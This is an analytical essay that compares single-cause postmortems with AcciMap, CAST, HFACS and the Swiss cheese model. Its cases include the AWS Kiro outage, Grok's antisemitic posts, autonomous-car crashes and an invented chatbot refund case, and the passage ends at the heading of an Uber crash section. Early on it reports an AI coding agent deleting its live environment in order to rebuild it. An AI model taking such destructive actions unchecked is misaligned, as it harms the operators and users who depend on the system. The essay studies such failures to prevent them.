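# Reconstructing AI incidents with multi-causal accident analysis: do AcciMap, CAST and the Swiss cheese model teach different lessons from single-cause postmortems?

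## Single-cause and multi-cause explanations of AI failures

Accident analysis is the study of why harmful events happen and how to prevent them. Its methods come mostly from industries such as aviation, chemicals and nuclear power, and researchers have begun to apply them to artificial intelligence (AI). Some explanations trace an accident to one main cause, while others trace it to many causes spread across people, software, companies and regulators. The Swiss cheese model, AcciMap and CAST are three established methods for producing multi-cause explanations. These explanations take more work, which is worth doing only if it leads people to change something they would otherwise have left alone.

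In December 2025, a service of Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, had a small outage. A single-cause explanation is that an employee's account had broader permissions than it should have had. A multi-cause explanation is that an AI coding agent called Kiro deleted the environment it was working in to rebuild it, engineers let the agent work without intervening, the account's permissions allowed the deletion, and no rule yet required a colleague to review it first.

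The short version comes from Amazon, which blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI" and said the interruption affected one cost-tracking service in one of its 39 regions. The longer version draws mainly on Financial Times reporting, as summarised by Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* and The Decoder. The point about review is an inference from Amazon's statement, which lists mandatory peer review among the safeguards the company introduced afterwards. Nobody disputes the role of the permissions, but there is disagreement over whether anything else was a cause. Amazon called the involvement of AI tools a "coincidence", arguing that any developer tool or manual action could have done the same, while a senior employee told the Financial Times that such outages were "small but entirely foreseeable".

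An *AI incident* is an event in which the development, use or failure of an AI system leads to harm, or nearly does. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares existing definitions and finds that they disagree about near misses. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, and the EU's AI Act count only harm that has happened, while the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported cases, also includes near misses. Including them makes sense for anyone who wants to learn from failures, because luck often decides whether a failure hurts someone. The Kiro outage only just qualifies as an incident, since Amazon says that no customer asked about it.

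A *single-cause postmortem* is an explanation of a failure that gives one main cause and one matching fix. A *contributing factor* is a condition, decision or action that helped produce the harm but was not sufficient to cause it alone. The broad permissions at Amazon were a contributing factor, since an account can have such permissions for years without harm until a person or program uses them to delete a live environment.

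An *added lesson* is a recommendation from a multi-causal analysis that addresses an actor or safeguard the single-cause explanation did not. A limit on what Kiro may delete, regardless of whose account it runs under, would be an added lesson unless it is already among the "numerous safeguards" that Amazon mentioned but mostly did not describe. Peer review would not be one, because Amazon came up with it without a multi-causal analysis.

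### Why organisations stop at one cause

The plainest reason for giving a single cause is speed. On 8 July 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, praised Adolf Hitler in public replies and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI paused the replies that evening. Within days, KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) quoted an apology in which xAI said the "root cause" was an update to code that feeds into the bot, and that the update was live for 16 hours and independent of the underlying language model. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reported a fix that matched this cause, saying the team had "removed that deprecated code and refactored the entire system". The public wanted an answer within days, and engineers can find a code change in that time.

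Grok had already engaged in Holocaust denial in May. xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" and promised checks to prevent anyone from altering the bot's prompts (its standing instructions) without review. In the *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (July 2025), US lawmakers asked what had become of those checks and whether tests before either update had shown warning signs. The checks covered prompts, but xAI attributed the July fault to code, so the checks may have worked perfectly and had no bearing on July. That would itself be a reason to look at how xAI tests all changes before release, which neither explanation covered.

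Liability also favours single-cause explanations, since a company that blames a bad update or a careless employee admits less than one that blames its own process for approving releases. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) classified publicly reported responses to AI incidents, starting from 9,705 entries in three databases, and made avoidance and denial a separate category. They draw on crisis communication research that treats scapegoating as a denial strategy. They argue that denial protects a reputation but delays information that regulators, courts and the public need to reduce the harm. Their evidence is one media article per entry, so it covers what companies said in public, and internal reviews may well have gone further. But internal reports can also be incomplete. Chemical Processing's *Get To The Root Of Accidents* describes investigators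 who identify causes and then leave them out of the record, frequently because of organisational politics.

A single cause also has a repair that is easy to name, and the usual terms encourage people to look for one cause. Hospitals routinely carry out "root cause analysis" after something goes wrong. Peerally, Carr and colleagues (2017), in *The problem with root cause analysis*, consider the name the first problem because it implies that there is one root cause, or at most a few. A draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI also asked for root cause analysis, but the EU had not described how to do it, as Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) pointed out in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*.

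### Accidents without a broken part

The main objection to stopping at one cause is that an accident can happen even when every component works as its designers intended. Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, illustrates this with a 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, the Netherlands. Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer, developed CAST and advocates for it, but the sequence of events comes from the official Dutch investigation.

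Operators were restarting a reactor after maintenance and warming it with ethylbenzene, a liquid that everyone at the plant believed could not react with the catalyst pellets inside. The two did react, and produced gas. When the liquid in a connected vessel rose too high, an automatic protection system closed the path to the flare, where the plant burns off waste gas, to keep liquid out of the flare. The system worked as designed, but it also trapped the gas. Pressure rose faster than the relief valves could handle, and the reactor exploded.

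An investigator looking for a broken part finds none here and is likely to focus on the operators, who had added heat when the reactor was already too hot and had not used the manual trip switches. Leveson asks instead why this seemed reasonable to them. Nobody had trained them to start up the plant. Their displays did not show how fast the temperature was rising, they expected alarms and pressure swings during a restart, and they thought the reactor was warming too slowly. An earlier problem was that the catalyst's composition had changed since tests found it harmless, and nobody had repeated the tests, even though the new catalyst had led to similar incidents at other Shell sites.

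Leveson sorts these factors into three levels: the events, the conditions that directly produced them, and the systemic reasons those conditions existed. The levels matter because some fixes protect more plants than others. Better training for this crew protects only their plant, while an effective rule requiring new tests when a material changes also protects plants that have never had such an accident.

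The objection is stronger for software, which does not wear out like a valve. In Leveson's view, most losses involving software come from code doing what its developers wanted in a situation where that was unsafe. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) extend the point to machine learning. (AUC is a common score for a model's accuracy.) They argue that a model's results on bias or safety tests are properties of one component, and that good results are necessary but don't establish that the whole arrangement of model, users, company and incentives is safe.

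The other objection is that explanations tend to stop too early. An event chain is a sequence in which each event triggers the next, and anyone tracing it backwards has to stop somewhere. Following Leveson, Dobbe (2022) argues in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* that people usually stop at a technical fault or an operator's mistake and so miss the systemic factors. Dobbe's example is a May 2016 crash near Williston, Florida, in which a Tesla on "Autopilot" failed to brake for a truck crossing the highway, killing the Tesla's driver, Joshua Brown. In its first statement, Tesla said that neither Autopilot nor the driver had noticed the white trailer against a bright sky, and stressed that drivers must keep their hands on the wheel.

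The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, agreed that the car driver and the truck driver had both made errors. It also found that Tesla's design let drivers disengage for long periods and use the system in ways the company warned against, and that the system was not designed to recognise a truck crossing its path. These findings call for changes by the manufacturer, while Tesla's explanation only asks drivers to pay more attention. According to Dobbe, the changes include preventing prolonged disengagement and either making crossing trucks detectable or confining the vision system to situations where its errors cannot lead to danger.

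Hindsight bias helps explain why operators get so much of the blame. Once people know the outcome, they tend to see it as more foreseeable than it was, so they focus on what the operator did wrong rather than on what seemed sensible at the time. Kroll and colleagues add a less psychological reason, from the researcher Madeleine Elish. After Air France flight 447 crashed, the autopilot turned out not to have malfunctioned in any way its certification covered. That left the pilots as the only part of the system that could have malfunctioned, although Elish locates the main causes in the interaction between pilots and automation, which no certificate covers. She calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the blame as the front of a car absorbs an impact.

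Kroll and colleagues expect the same wherever a company puts a "human in the loop" of an AI system. If a medical chatbot recommends the wrong drug, for example, the nurse who did not catch it would get the blame. The disasters they cite are hand-picked, so they show that this happens, but not how often.

### What speaks for a single cause

None of these authors denies that parts break. Leveson says that component failures still cause accidents and that her approach extends the older one. Sometimes a single defect is the main cause. Kroll and colleagues mention two faults in Intel processors, FDIV and f00f, that complete testing would have revealed. A study of regulators and company culture would probably have added little to the urgent task of correcting the chips.

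A quick fix can also be right before anyone fully understands what caused an incident. xAI was right to stop Grok from posting the same evening, when no multi-causal study could have been ready. The dispute is only about whether the inquiry should end once the immediate danger has passed.

Amazon's account is defensible, since the outage would not have happened without the excess permissions, whatever the agent decided. But the service would probably also have stayed up if the agent had chosen a gentler repair, or if a colleague had looked at the change and objected. This kind of reasoning can show that a factor mattered, but it cannot single one out. It makes sense to fix the permissions first because they are easy to correct and the correction also protects against careless people and other tools, but this does not settle the question about the agent.

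When an analysis lists many causes, nobody may be held responsible for any of them. Dobbe acknowledges that people sometimes see system safety as a way to shift accountability from humans to "the system", but replies that in practice it has helped to structure individual responsibility, citing aviation and health care. This reply is plausible when each recommendation is addressed to a specific person or organization, but the worry seems justified when an analysis ends in a general call for better culture.

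### A fair comparison in five steps

Multi-causal analysis has to be compared with an account that somebody actually gave, because it easily looks good against a weak, invented one. Many official reports already list several causes. When an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, most journalism concentrated on the distracted test driver, but the NTSB also named Uber's risk assessment, its oversight of drivers and its safety culture. Leveson likewise praises the Dutch report on Moerdijk for going well beyond a list of failures. A reconstruction that adds a great deal to a newspaper story may therefore add nothing to the official report. The comparison takes the same five steps in every case, illustrated here with the Kiro outage.

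1. Record the explanation actually given, and by whom. For Kiro this is Amazon's public statement.
2. Reconstruct the event with a multi-causal method. Sidhu and colleagues describe incident analysis in AI safety as "nascent", so a published reconstruction often does not exist, as seems to be so here, and the public record has to serve.
3. Set out both lists of recommendations, sorted by who must act. Amazon's statement covers those who manage access and those who review changes. A reconstruction would probably also address Kiro's developers and the managers who promoted the tool.
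4. Pick out the added lessons and weigh the evidence for each. Engadget reports that Amazon's leadership set a goal of 80 percent weekly use of Kiro and tracked adoption closely. This is a plausible source of pressure, but nothing published connects it to the engineers' conduct in December, so a lesson about usage targets rests on weaker ground than one about what the agent may delete.
5. Find out what happened afterwards: whether anyone adopted the lesson, and whether a similar failure came back. Employees told the Financial Times that this was at least the second such disruption in recent months. Amazon calls the claim of a second event "entirely false", and the point stays open.

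The number of recommendations an analysis produces is weak evidence of its quality. Leveson reports a trial at a fertiliser plant in which an experienced team using HAZOP, a traditional method for finding hazards in advance, produced 436 actions but missed a requirement for a valve that later contributed to a hydrogen fire. The trial tested prediction rather than accident analysis, and Leveson was describing it in support of her own rival method. But the researchers used a good measure, comparing each team's recommendations with the corrections the plant needed after a real incident that neither team knew about.

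## How the Swiss cheese model, AcciMap and CAST are carried out

Analysts who start from the same facts about an accident can record different things, depending on their method. With the Swiss cheese model, they look for gaps in the defences. With AcciMap, they trace causes upwards from the equipment to the government. With CAST, they ask why nobody kept the system within safe limits. Wong and Pawlicki (2025), in *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques*, attribute such differences to the *accident model* behind each method, meaning its assumptions about how accidents happen. These assumptions shape the procedure and, through it, the findings. A small invented case makes the differences easier to see.

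### The invented case: a refund that the shop does not give

An online lamp shop has rented a customer-service chatbot from a software supplier since January. The chatbot answers from the shop's help page, which promises a full refund on any item returned within 30 days. On 1 March the sales manager ends refunds on sale items and updates the terms and conditions, but nobody updates the help page. On 10 May a customer asks whether she can return a lamp from the sale, and the chatbot tells her she has 30 days. She buys the lamp the next morning for €240. A week later she asks for her money back, and the returns desk refuses.

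Three checks could have stopped this incident. A filter compares each answer with the help page before the customer sees it. A second language model uses the same page to rate the accuracy of every answer about money. In the evening, an employee reads the day's refund chats and writes to any customer who got a wrong answer. Her manager has told her to check the chats against the help page, so she marked this chat correct.

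Asking around the shop turns up more. The owner cut the support team from six people to two when the chatbot arrived, and the reviewer now reads 300 chats an evening. In April, staff at the returns desk turned away four customers with the same complaint but had nobody to report it to. The supplier's contract makes the shop responsible for the help page. The national consumer authority's guidance on misleading offers does not mention chatbots.

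The shop explains that its help page was out of date and says it has corrected it. This single-cause postmortem is accurate, and the fix is necessary. But the same thing can happen at the next rule change, because it is still nobody's job to update the page.

### The Swiss cheese model and HFACS

The psychologist James Reason proposed the Swiss cheese model in 1990 and later explained it to doctors in a short article, *Human error* (Reason, 2000). Hazardous systems have many layers of defence, including alarms, automatic shutdowns, trained people and written procedures. Reason pictures each layer as a slice of cheese with holes that keep opening, closing and moving. A hole in one slice usually does no harm because another slice stops the hazard. An accident happens when the holes in many slices line up for a moment.

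Reason attributes the holes to two kinds of factor. An *active failure* is an error or violation close in time to the harm, usually by a person at the front line. A *latent condition* is a weakness that someone created earlier, often through design or management, and that goes unnoticed until an accident. He thinks nearly all accidents involve both. He adds that the decisions behind latent conditions may be mistaken, "but they need not be". For example, the lamp shop's owner may have been right to buy a chatbot.

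The article offers a picture more than a procedure, but an analyst can turn it into one:

1. List the defences in the order in which the hazard met them.
2. Describe the hole in each defence.
3. Decide whether each hole came from an active failure or a latent condition, and look for the latent conditions behind the active failures.
4. Propose ways to close the holes, giving priority to the latent conditions.

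In the lamp shop, the hazard is a wrong answer about refunds. The filter and the second model both had a hole because they relied on a page that had been wrong for ten weeks, which is a latent condition. The reviewer's approval is an active failure, though a mild one, since she followed her instructions. The instruction and perhaps her workload contributed to it. Reason distinguishes latent conditions that provoke errors, such as time pressure (here, the 300 chats), from those that leave long-lasting gaps in a defence, such as an unworkable procedure (here, the instruction).

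Reason compares active failures to mosquitoes, which keep coming even when people swat them, and latent conditions to the swamps where they breed. Retraining the reviewer would address only the active failure, since she already does what her manager asked and the next reviewer would approve the same answer. Making someone responsible for updating every copy of a rule when it changes would address one latent condition, which the shop's own fix did not do. Reason also favors working on latent conditions because people can find them before anything goes wrong. The shop could have noticed in March that its two texts disagreed.

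The picture does not tell an analyst which kinds of hole to look for. The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS) fills this gap with a checklist. Scott Shappell and Douglas Wiegmann developed it for military aviation, and it sorts failures into four levels:

- **Unsafe acts** are errors and violations at the front line. The reviewer's approval of the wrong answer belongs here.
- **Preconditions for unsafe acts** are circumstances that make such acts more likely, such as fatigue, poor communication or badly designed tools. The 300 chats an evening would go here.
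- **Unsafe supervision** covers the managers directly above the front line. The support manager's instruction to check every chat against a single page is an example.
- **Organisational influences** are decisions about resources, procedures and culture at the top. The shop has no procedure for passing on a rule change, and the owner cut the support team.

Because every analyst uses the same categories, a company can count them across hundreds of accidents and see, for example, that supervision is a frequent problem. But the analyst finds only what fits the categories. The original version of HFACS stops at the top of the organisation, so it has no obvious category for the supplier or the consumer authority, although some later versions add a level for outside influences. HFACS also centres on human error. The lamp shop's filter worked exactly as its designers intended, and an analyst using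 HFACS can record this only as part of the reviewer's working environment.

### Why the failure rates of layers rarely multiply

The picture of several slices can lead readers to multiply the miss rates of the checks, which often gives the wrong combined rate. Suppose each of the shop's three checks misses 10% of the wrong answers that reach it. Of 10,000 wrong answers, the filter would let 1,000 through, the second model would let through 100 of those, and the reviewer would miss 10. This calculation gives a combined miss rate of 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%.

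This holds only if the checks are independent, meaning that answers missed by earlier checks are no harder than others for later checks to catch. The correct calculation multiplies the filter's miss rate by the second model's miss rate *on answers the filter missed*, and then by the reviewer's miss rate *on answers both missed*. If all three checks miss the same answers, the last two rates are 100%, and the result is 0.1 × 1 × 1 = 0.1, or 10%, the same as with the filter alone.

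Most real cases lie in between, but a small overlap is enough to spoil the result. Say that 5% of the chatbot's wrong answers come from outdated text on the help page, and that all three checks miss every one of these. Each check still misses 10% overall, so it misses about 5.3% of the remaining wrong answers, and on those the checks are independent. In general, if *s* is the share of wrong answers that every check misses for a common reason, *m* is each check's overall miss rate and *n* is the number of checks, then the share that gets through is

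*s* + (1 − *s*) × ((*m* − *s*) / (1 − *s*))ⁿ.

With *s* = 5%, *m* = 10% and *n* = 3, this comes to 5.01%, about fifty times the figure for independent checks. A fourth check of the same kind would lower it only to 5.00%. Letting one check use the current terms and conditions would help the shop much more. Overlap can also be lower than chance. Three checks that each miss a different 10% would let nothing through. The result therefore depends on how different the checks are, as well as how many there are.

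Wong and Pawlicki distinguish two ways redundant checks can fail together. A *common-cause failure* occurs when the same circumstance defeats several checks, as when every physicist checking a treatment plan in a busy clinic is under time pressure. A *common-mode failure* occurs when the checks fail in the same way, possibly for different reasons, as when one physicist misses an item because of stress and another because of a confusing display. The lamp shop's failure is of both kinds, since one outdated page leads three checks to approve the same wrong answer.

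A person added to check an AI system may not be an independent layer. Walsh and Schulker (2025) warn in *Applications of CAST to Understand and Mitigate Risks in AI Systems* that people may trust an algorithm too much or share its biases. Investigators can test for independence by running the same set of known wrong answers past every check and counting those that pass them all. Measuring each check separately cannot show how many errors they all miss.

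Extra layers can also hide the decay of earlier ones. When a later check catches an error, people rarely notice that an earlier check missed it, so they don't repair the earlier one. Leveson cites the 1984 gas disaster at Bhopal in India, where the chemical plant had many defences, but poor maintenance, flawed design and economic pressure undermined them. Some, including the refrigeration, had been switched off. Counting the defences on paper would have made the plant look safer than it was.

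Reason never claimed that holes appear independently, so none of this contradicts him. But his picture has no obvious way to show a single weakness that runs through several slices, so an analyst has to add it.

### AcciMap

An AcciMap diagram can show one factor contributing to many others, with arrows from its box to theirs. The method grew out of a framework that the Danish researcher Jens Rasmussen published in 1997. Rasmussen observed that different disciplines study risk at different levels of society. Human factors research studies the individual, management science the company, and law and politics the state. He argued that adding these separate accounts together would not explain accidents, and described safety as a problem of control that involves all the levels.

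He also explained how safe systems become unsafe without anyone intending it. People try to save effort and organisations try to save money. Each saving makes sense locally, but together the savings move the work towards the limit of what is safe. In the lamp shop, the owner saved wages, the sales manager saved time by changing only one document, and the support manager gave the reviewer the quickest source to check. None of these decisions alone would have caused the loss.

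An AcciMap usually has six levels, which from top to bottom are government policy and budgeting, regulators and associations, company management, technical and operational management, events and people's actions, and equipment and surroundings. Analysts adapt the levels to the case. Wong and Pawlicki use only three in a short example from a cancer clinic, and five are enough for the lamp shop.

Under recent guidelines, the analyst first sets the aim of the analysis, collects data and chooses the levels. The analyst then draws an *Actor Map*, a chart that lists who shared responsibility for safety at each level. Drawing it before mapping the causes brings in people whom no one has yet blamed. The table below combines the lamp shop's Actor Map with the boxes of its AcciMap.

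| Level | Actor Map | AcciMap boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Government and regulators | Consumer authority | Guidance on misleading offers omits chatbots |
| Company management | Shop owner, supplier's managers | Nobody has the job of keeping copies of a rule consistent; contract requires no new test when a rule changes; support team cut from six to two |
| Operational management | Sales manager, support manager, head of returns | Rule change reaches only the terms and conditions; reviewer told to use the help page; no route for reporting disputed promises |
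| Events and actions | Reviewer, returns staff, customer | Chatbot promises a refund; reviewer approves the answer; customer buys the lamp; shop refuses the refund |
| Equipment | Chatbot, filter, second model, help page | Help page out of date; both automatic checks rely on it |

HPOG's *The AcciMap approach*, a guide from a human performance group in the oil and gas industry, recommends filling in the bottom two rows first, because they hold the causes that an ordinary investigation has already found. The analyst then takes one box at a time, asks why it happened, and looks for contributing factors further up. For example, the help page was out of date because the sales manager had changed only the terms and conditions, and that happened because nobody had the job of keeping the copies consistent. The analyst repeats this for every box in the bottom rows and joins causes to effects with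 arrows.

An analyst draws an arrow from a cause A to an effect B only if B would probably not have occurred without A, and A led to B with no missing step in between. The arrow from the sales manager's partial change to the outdated page meets both conditions. An arrow from the staff cuts to the outdated page fails the second because it skips a step. One of the four people who left may have looked after the page, but an analyst would have to confirm this and add a box for it.

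The tests are most useful for removing boxes that merely sound right. They rule out, for example, the likely suggestion that the supplier did not test the chatbot enough before its launch. The launch was in January, when the help page was still correct, so even a perfect test would have found nothing wrong with this answer. The missing requirement to retest after a rule change can stay, provided the new test would check answers against the current terms and not the help page.

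Other arrows remain guesses. With half as many chats, the reviewer might have had time to open the terms and conditions, but nothing prompted her to, so she might still have missed the mistake. An analyst should ask her before drawing that arrow, and leave it out or mark it as doubtful if her answer is unclear. The first test also fails when two factors are each enough to produce the same effect. Suppose the sales manager had sent the support team no notice of the change, and the team's inbox was broken that week anyway. Removing either problem alone changes nothing, so neither passes the test, although together they explain why the team knew nothing. The analyst has to test such factors as a pair.

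HPOG acknowledges that any chain of causes could in theory go back to the big bang, and advises including the factors a reader needs to understand what happened, but no more. Each chain should reach at least the organisational level. The wording in each box should show what could have been different, so "inadequate training" is better than "training", which is too vague. Boxes at the organisational level and above should not mention individuals.

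To draw recommendations, the analyst goes through the boxes and picks out every factor that someone could change, control or compensate for. Each of these gets at least one recommendation, which states exactly what to do and who has to do it. The final list is grouped by who must act. For the lamp shop it might read as follows:

- The owner gives one person responsibility for all published copies of the refund rule.
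- The support manager has the reviewer check refund chats against the terms and conditions.
- The head of returns sends every disputed promise to the support team.
- The supplier tests the chatbot again whenever a customer changes a rule.
- The consumer authority adds chatbots to its guidance.

All five would be added lessons, but the evidence for them is not equally strong. The first addresses a gap that led directly to the outdated page, while the last depends on the owner having read the guidance and acted on it, which a single refund dispute cannot establish. An AcciMap uses the same box size and arrow thickness for both, so analysts have to record the strength of the evidence separately.

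### The theory behind CAST

CAST (Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory) is based on Leveson's theory STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which holds that accidents result from inadequate control of a system's behaviour. Leveson's book *Engineering a Safer World* builds the theory on three concepts.

A *safety constraint* is a condition that the system must meet to avoid harm. A chemical plant might have the constraint that a certain substance must never touch water. "Safety" has a broad meaning here because the theory also counts financial losses as accidents. The lamp shop's main constraint is that it must not promise terms it will not honour.

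A *control structure* is a diagram of who or what controls whom, with commands going down and feedback going up. The controllers can be people, companies, regulators or software. Commands include laws, budgets and instructions, and feedback includes measurements, audits and complaints.

A *process model* is a controller's representation of the state of what it controls. A thermostat's process model contains little more than the current temperature and the set temperature. People have far richer models, but both kinds of controller can take the wrong action when the model does not match reality. The captain of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* believed that its doors were closed when he gave the order to leave the harbour, and the order made sense given that belief.

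Feedback keeps process models accurate only if it measures the right thing. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, operators commanded a valve to move and their display indicated that it had, but the designers had wired the display to show only that power had reached the valve. The lamp shop's filter has the same weakness. It shows only that an answer agrees with the help page, but everyone takes this to mean that the shop will honour the answer.

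Control therefore needs a goal, a means of acting, a way of observing the result, and an accurate model. If one of these is missing, a controller may give an unsafe command, omit a necessary one, give the right one too early or too late, or apply it for too short or too long a time. The chatbot's promise was an unsafe command in this sense and the reviewer's missing correction was an omission, and either can happen without any part of the system breaking.

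### The five steps of CAST

*Engineering a Safer World* describes CAST in nine steps, which newer guides condense into five: assemble basic information, model the control structure, analyse each component, identify flaws in the structure as a whole, and create an improvement programme. Analysts can return to earlier steps or skip ahead as new questions come up.

**Assemble basic information.** The analyst writes down the loss, the hazard that led to it, the safety constraints and the sequence of events, without yet judging anyone. At the lamp shop, the loss is the customer's €240, and the hazard is that the chatbot promises terms the shop will not honour. One constraint forbids such promises. Another requires the shop either to correct a wrong promise before the customer relies on it or to honour it. Constraints often pair prevention with a fallback in this way. In Leveson's book, the constraints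 for a contaminated water supply in Ontario are that the water must stay clean and that public health measures must limit the harm if it does not. The analyst also lists open questions, such as why the filter used the help page.

**Model the control structure.** This is usually a diagram with boxes and arrows, but a table can hold the same information.

| Controller | Commands going down | Feedback coming up |
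|---|---|---|
| Shop owner | Budgets and targets for sales, support and returns | Sales and number of chats handled; nothing about wrong answers |
| Sales manager | Refund rule, through the terms and conditions | Sales figures; nothing about disputed refunds |
| Support manager and reviewer | Help page, corrections to customers | Chat transcripts; nothing about whether the shop paid the refund |
| Supplier | Updates to the chatbot and its checks | Share of answers that pass the filter |
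| Returns desk | Approval or refusal of refunds | Complaints from customers, which go no further |

The right-hand column shows that the returns desk was the only part of the shop that knew the chatbot's promises were false, and that this information never reached anyone who could change the chatbot. This was easy to overlook in the list of events. If the four complaints in April had reached such a person, that person could have prevented the one in May. The AcciMap above includes the missing feedback as a box, but only because someone thought of it. CAST requires the analyst to fill in the feedback for every controller, so a gap is easy to notice.

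Wong and Pawlicki find a similar gap in their cancer clinic. A patient received radiation 10 cm from the intended place on a day when another urgent patient arrived by ambulance. The treatment staff believed they had only one urgent patient. In Wong and Pawlicki's sketch of the control structure, the links between the ambulance crew and these staff are missing. They made up plausible details to illustrate the methods, so the case shows what CAST can reveal, not what caused the actual error.

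**Analyse each component.** Starting at the bottom, the analyst asks what each controller was responsible for, what it contributed to the loss and why. Walsh and Schulker use these three headings when they apply CAST to a real AI incident. For the reviewer, the entry might look like this:

- *Responsibility:* find wrong answers about refunds and correct them before customers act on them.
- *Contribution:* approved the promise of a refund.
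- *Why it made sense:* she believed that the help page was current, her manager had told her to use it, two automatic checks had already passed the answer, and no complaint had ever reached her.

The last heading is central to the method. To guard against hindsight bias, *Engineering a Safer World* asks analysts to assume that people meant well and to work out why their actions seemed right with the information they had. The book treats "could have" and "should have" as warning signs, and Wong and Pawlicki note that CAST avoids phrases like "failure to". HPOG's guide to AcciMap, by contrast, recommends writing "operator failed to monitor temperature" because this makes clear what went wrong. That wording also encourages readers to look no further than the operator.

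Each explanation raises a question about the level above. Leveson's book demonstrates this with a fictional chemical plant, where a worker finds water in a tank that must stay dry. He assumes it is condensation and reports it to the maintenance manager, who tells him to dry the tank but does not investigate. The manager is short of staff and time, and nobody at the plant is responsible for investigating such findings. The plant manager, who is under pressure to raise production, never hears about the water. Blaming the worker would leave these problems in place.

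In the lamp shop, the analysis moves up in the same way from the reviewer to the support manager, who chose the help page because it was shorter than the terms and conditions, and then to the sales manager. The sales manager believed that the chatbot drew on the terms and conditions, so he thought he had updated it. An analysis that records only what he did not do can easily miss this false belief. The belief also suggests showing which texts the chatbot uses to anyone who changes a rule, rather than reminding people to be careful.

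**The analyst looks for flaws in the whole structure**, which are patterns that no single component explains, such as poor coordination, economic pressure or gradual change. At the lamp shop, the reviewer, the support manager and the supplier all treated the help page as correct, while the returns desk followed the terms and conditions. The situation also changed over time. The arrangement worked from January to March because the two texts happened to agree.

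Shared assumptions of this kind have caused much larger losses. A typing error in the data loaded into a rocket's computer led to the loss of a US Milstar military satellite. According to *Engineering a Safer World*, the error survived partly because each group of developers thought another was testing the software with the real data, when nobody was. An investigator who interviewed only one group would have heard a reasonable account.

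**Create an improvement programme.** Each recommendation has someone responsible for it and a way to check whether it works. CAST would support several of the AcciMap's recommendations, but it emphasises control and feedback. The shop could store the refund rule once and have the chatbot, help page and returns desk all use that copy. What the chatbot promises and what the returns desk does could then no longer diverge, which protects customers even if a reviewer is tired. The returns desk would report every disputed promise to the support team within a day, and the owner would see the monthly total. If the total did not fall, the shop would know that its fix had not worked.

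The full procedure takes a lot of work. Wong and Pawlicki report that health care staff find AcciMap fairly intuitive but time-consuming, while some struggle to understand and draw CAST's control structures. An analyst can save time by limiting the structure to two levels, which can still be informative, or by leaving out the diagram if another record shows how the system works. Work on an AcciMap can also be reused for CAST. *Taking a mixed-methods approach to collision investigation* describes how analysts of a road collision built their control structure from an existing Actor Map for Bangladesh. A company may also already have a control structure that it drew before anything went wrong. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) recommends this to developers of advanced AI because STPA, a related method for finding hazards in advance, uses the same kind of model as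 CAST, so a CAST investigation could start quickly.

### What each method can and cannot represent

Safety researchers do not fully agree on how to group these methods. Wong and Pawlicki count the Swiss cheese model among the chain-of-event models, in which causes follow one another in a line, and contrast it with AcciMap and CAST. *What do applications of system thinking analysis methods tell us about accident causation* (2019) lists four widely used "systems thinking" methods: AcciMap, STAMP with CAST, FRAM, and HFACS, which is based on Reason's Swiss cheese model. Each view is partly right, because Reason directs attention to managers and designers as much as Leveson does, but his model does not show the links between them.

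The difference between the methods is clearest when causes form a loop. Suppose a poor procedure leads to errors, staff do not report the errors because reporting is a nuisance, and managers keep the procedure because they hear of no errors. Each factor sustains the others. The Swiss cheese model cannot show this loop, and neither can an AcciMap that follows HPOG's rule that all arrows point down towards the outcome. CAST's control structure can, because it has arrows in both directions.

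CAST is less suited than HFACS to comparing many accidents. *A hybrid STAMP-fuzzy DEMATEL-ISM approach for analyzing the factors influencing building collapse* points out that STAMP, the model behind CAST, has no ready-made categories of cause, which makes it hard to compile statistics across accidents. It also criticises the method as slow and dependent on expert knowledge. A company investigating one serious accident may accept these drawbacks, but one with thousands of minor chatbot errors probably needs to start with a checklist and use CAST for a few selected cases. Investigators can also use other tools, such as fault trees, which analysts have applied to the Uber crash in Arizona. Whether two people using the same method would reach the same findings is a separate question from what the method can express.

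| What the analyst wants to show | Swiss cheese model | HFACS | AcciMap | CAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several defences that let one hazard through | Yes, its main purpose | Only as separate entries | Yes, as boxes | Yes, as controls that did not enforce a constraint |
| One weakness behind several defences | Not without an addition to the picture | No | Yes, one box with several arrows | Yes, for example as a shared false belief |
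| Regulators, suppliers and market pressure | Rarely | Not in the original four levels | Yes, in the upper rows | Yes, if the control structure includes them |
| Which factor led to which | No | No | Yes, through tested arrows | In the written explanation; the arrows show control and feedback |
| Missing feedback | Only as another hole | Only under a general category | If the analyst thinks of it | Yes, as a gap in the control structure |
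| Factors that sustain one another | No | No | Not if all arrows point down | Yes |
| Harm although every part worked as designed | With difficulty, since each slice needs a hole | With difficulty, since it classifies human failures | Yes, though its wording favours failures | Yes, a main reason for its development |
| Patterns across many accidents | No | Yes, by counting categories | Only after someone classifies the boxes | Poorly, for lack of fixed categories |

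## The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving car that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The crash is the closest thing to a direct test of multi-causal methods on an AI failure, because Stanton, Salmon and colleagues applied eight methods to it, including AcciMap, HFACS and CAST, in *Models and Methods for Collision Analysis*. They had only early information. The NTSB finished the official investigation later and reported it in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Its investigators had the car's data, the camera footage and interviews with Uber staff, so their findings are a good check on the results of the eight methods.

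### The last six seconds

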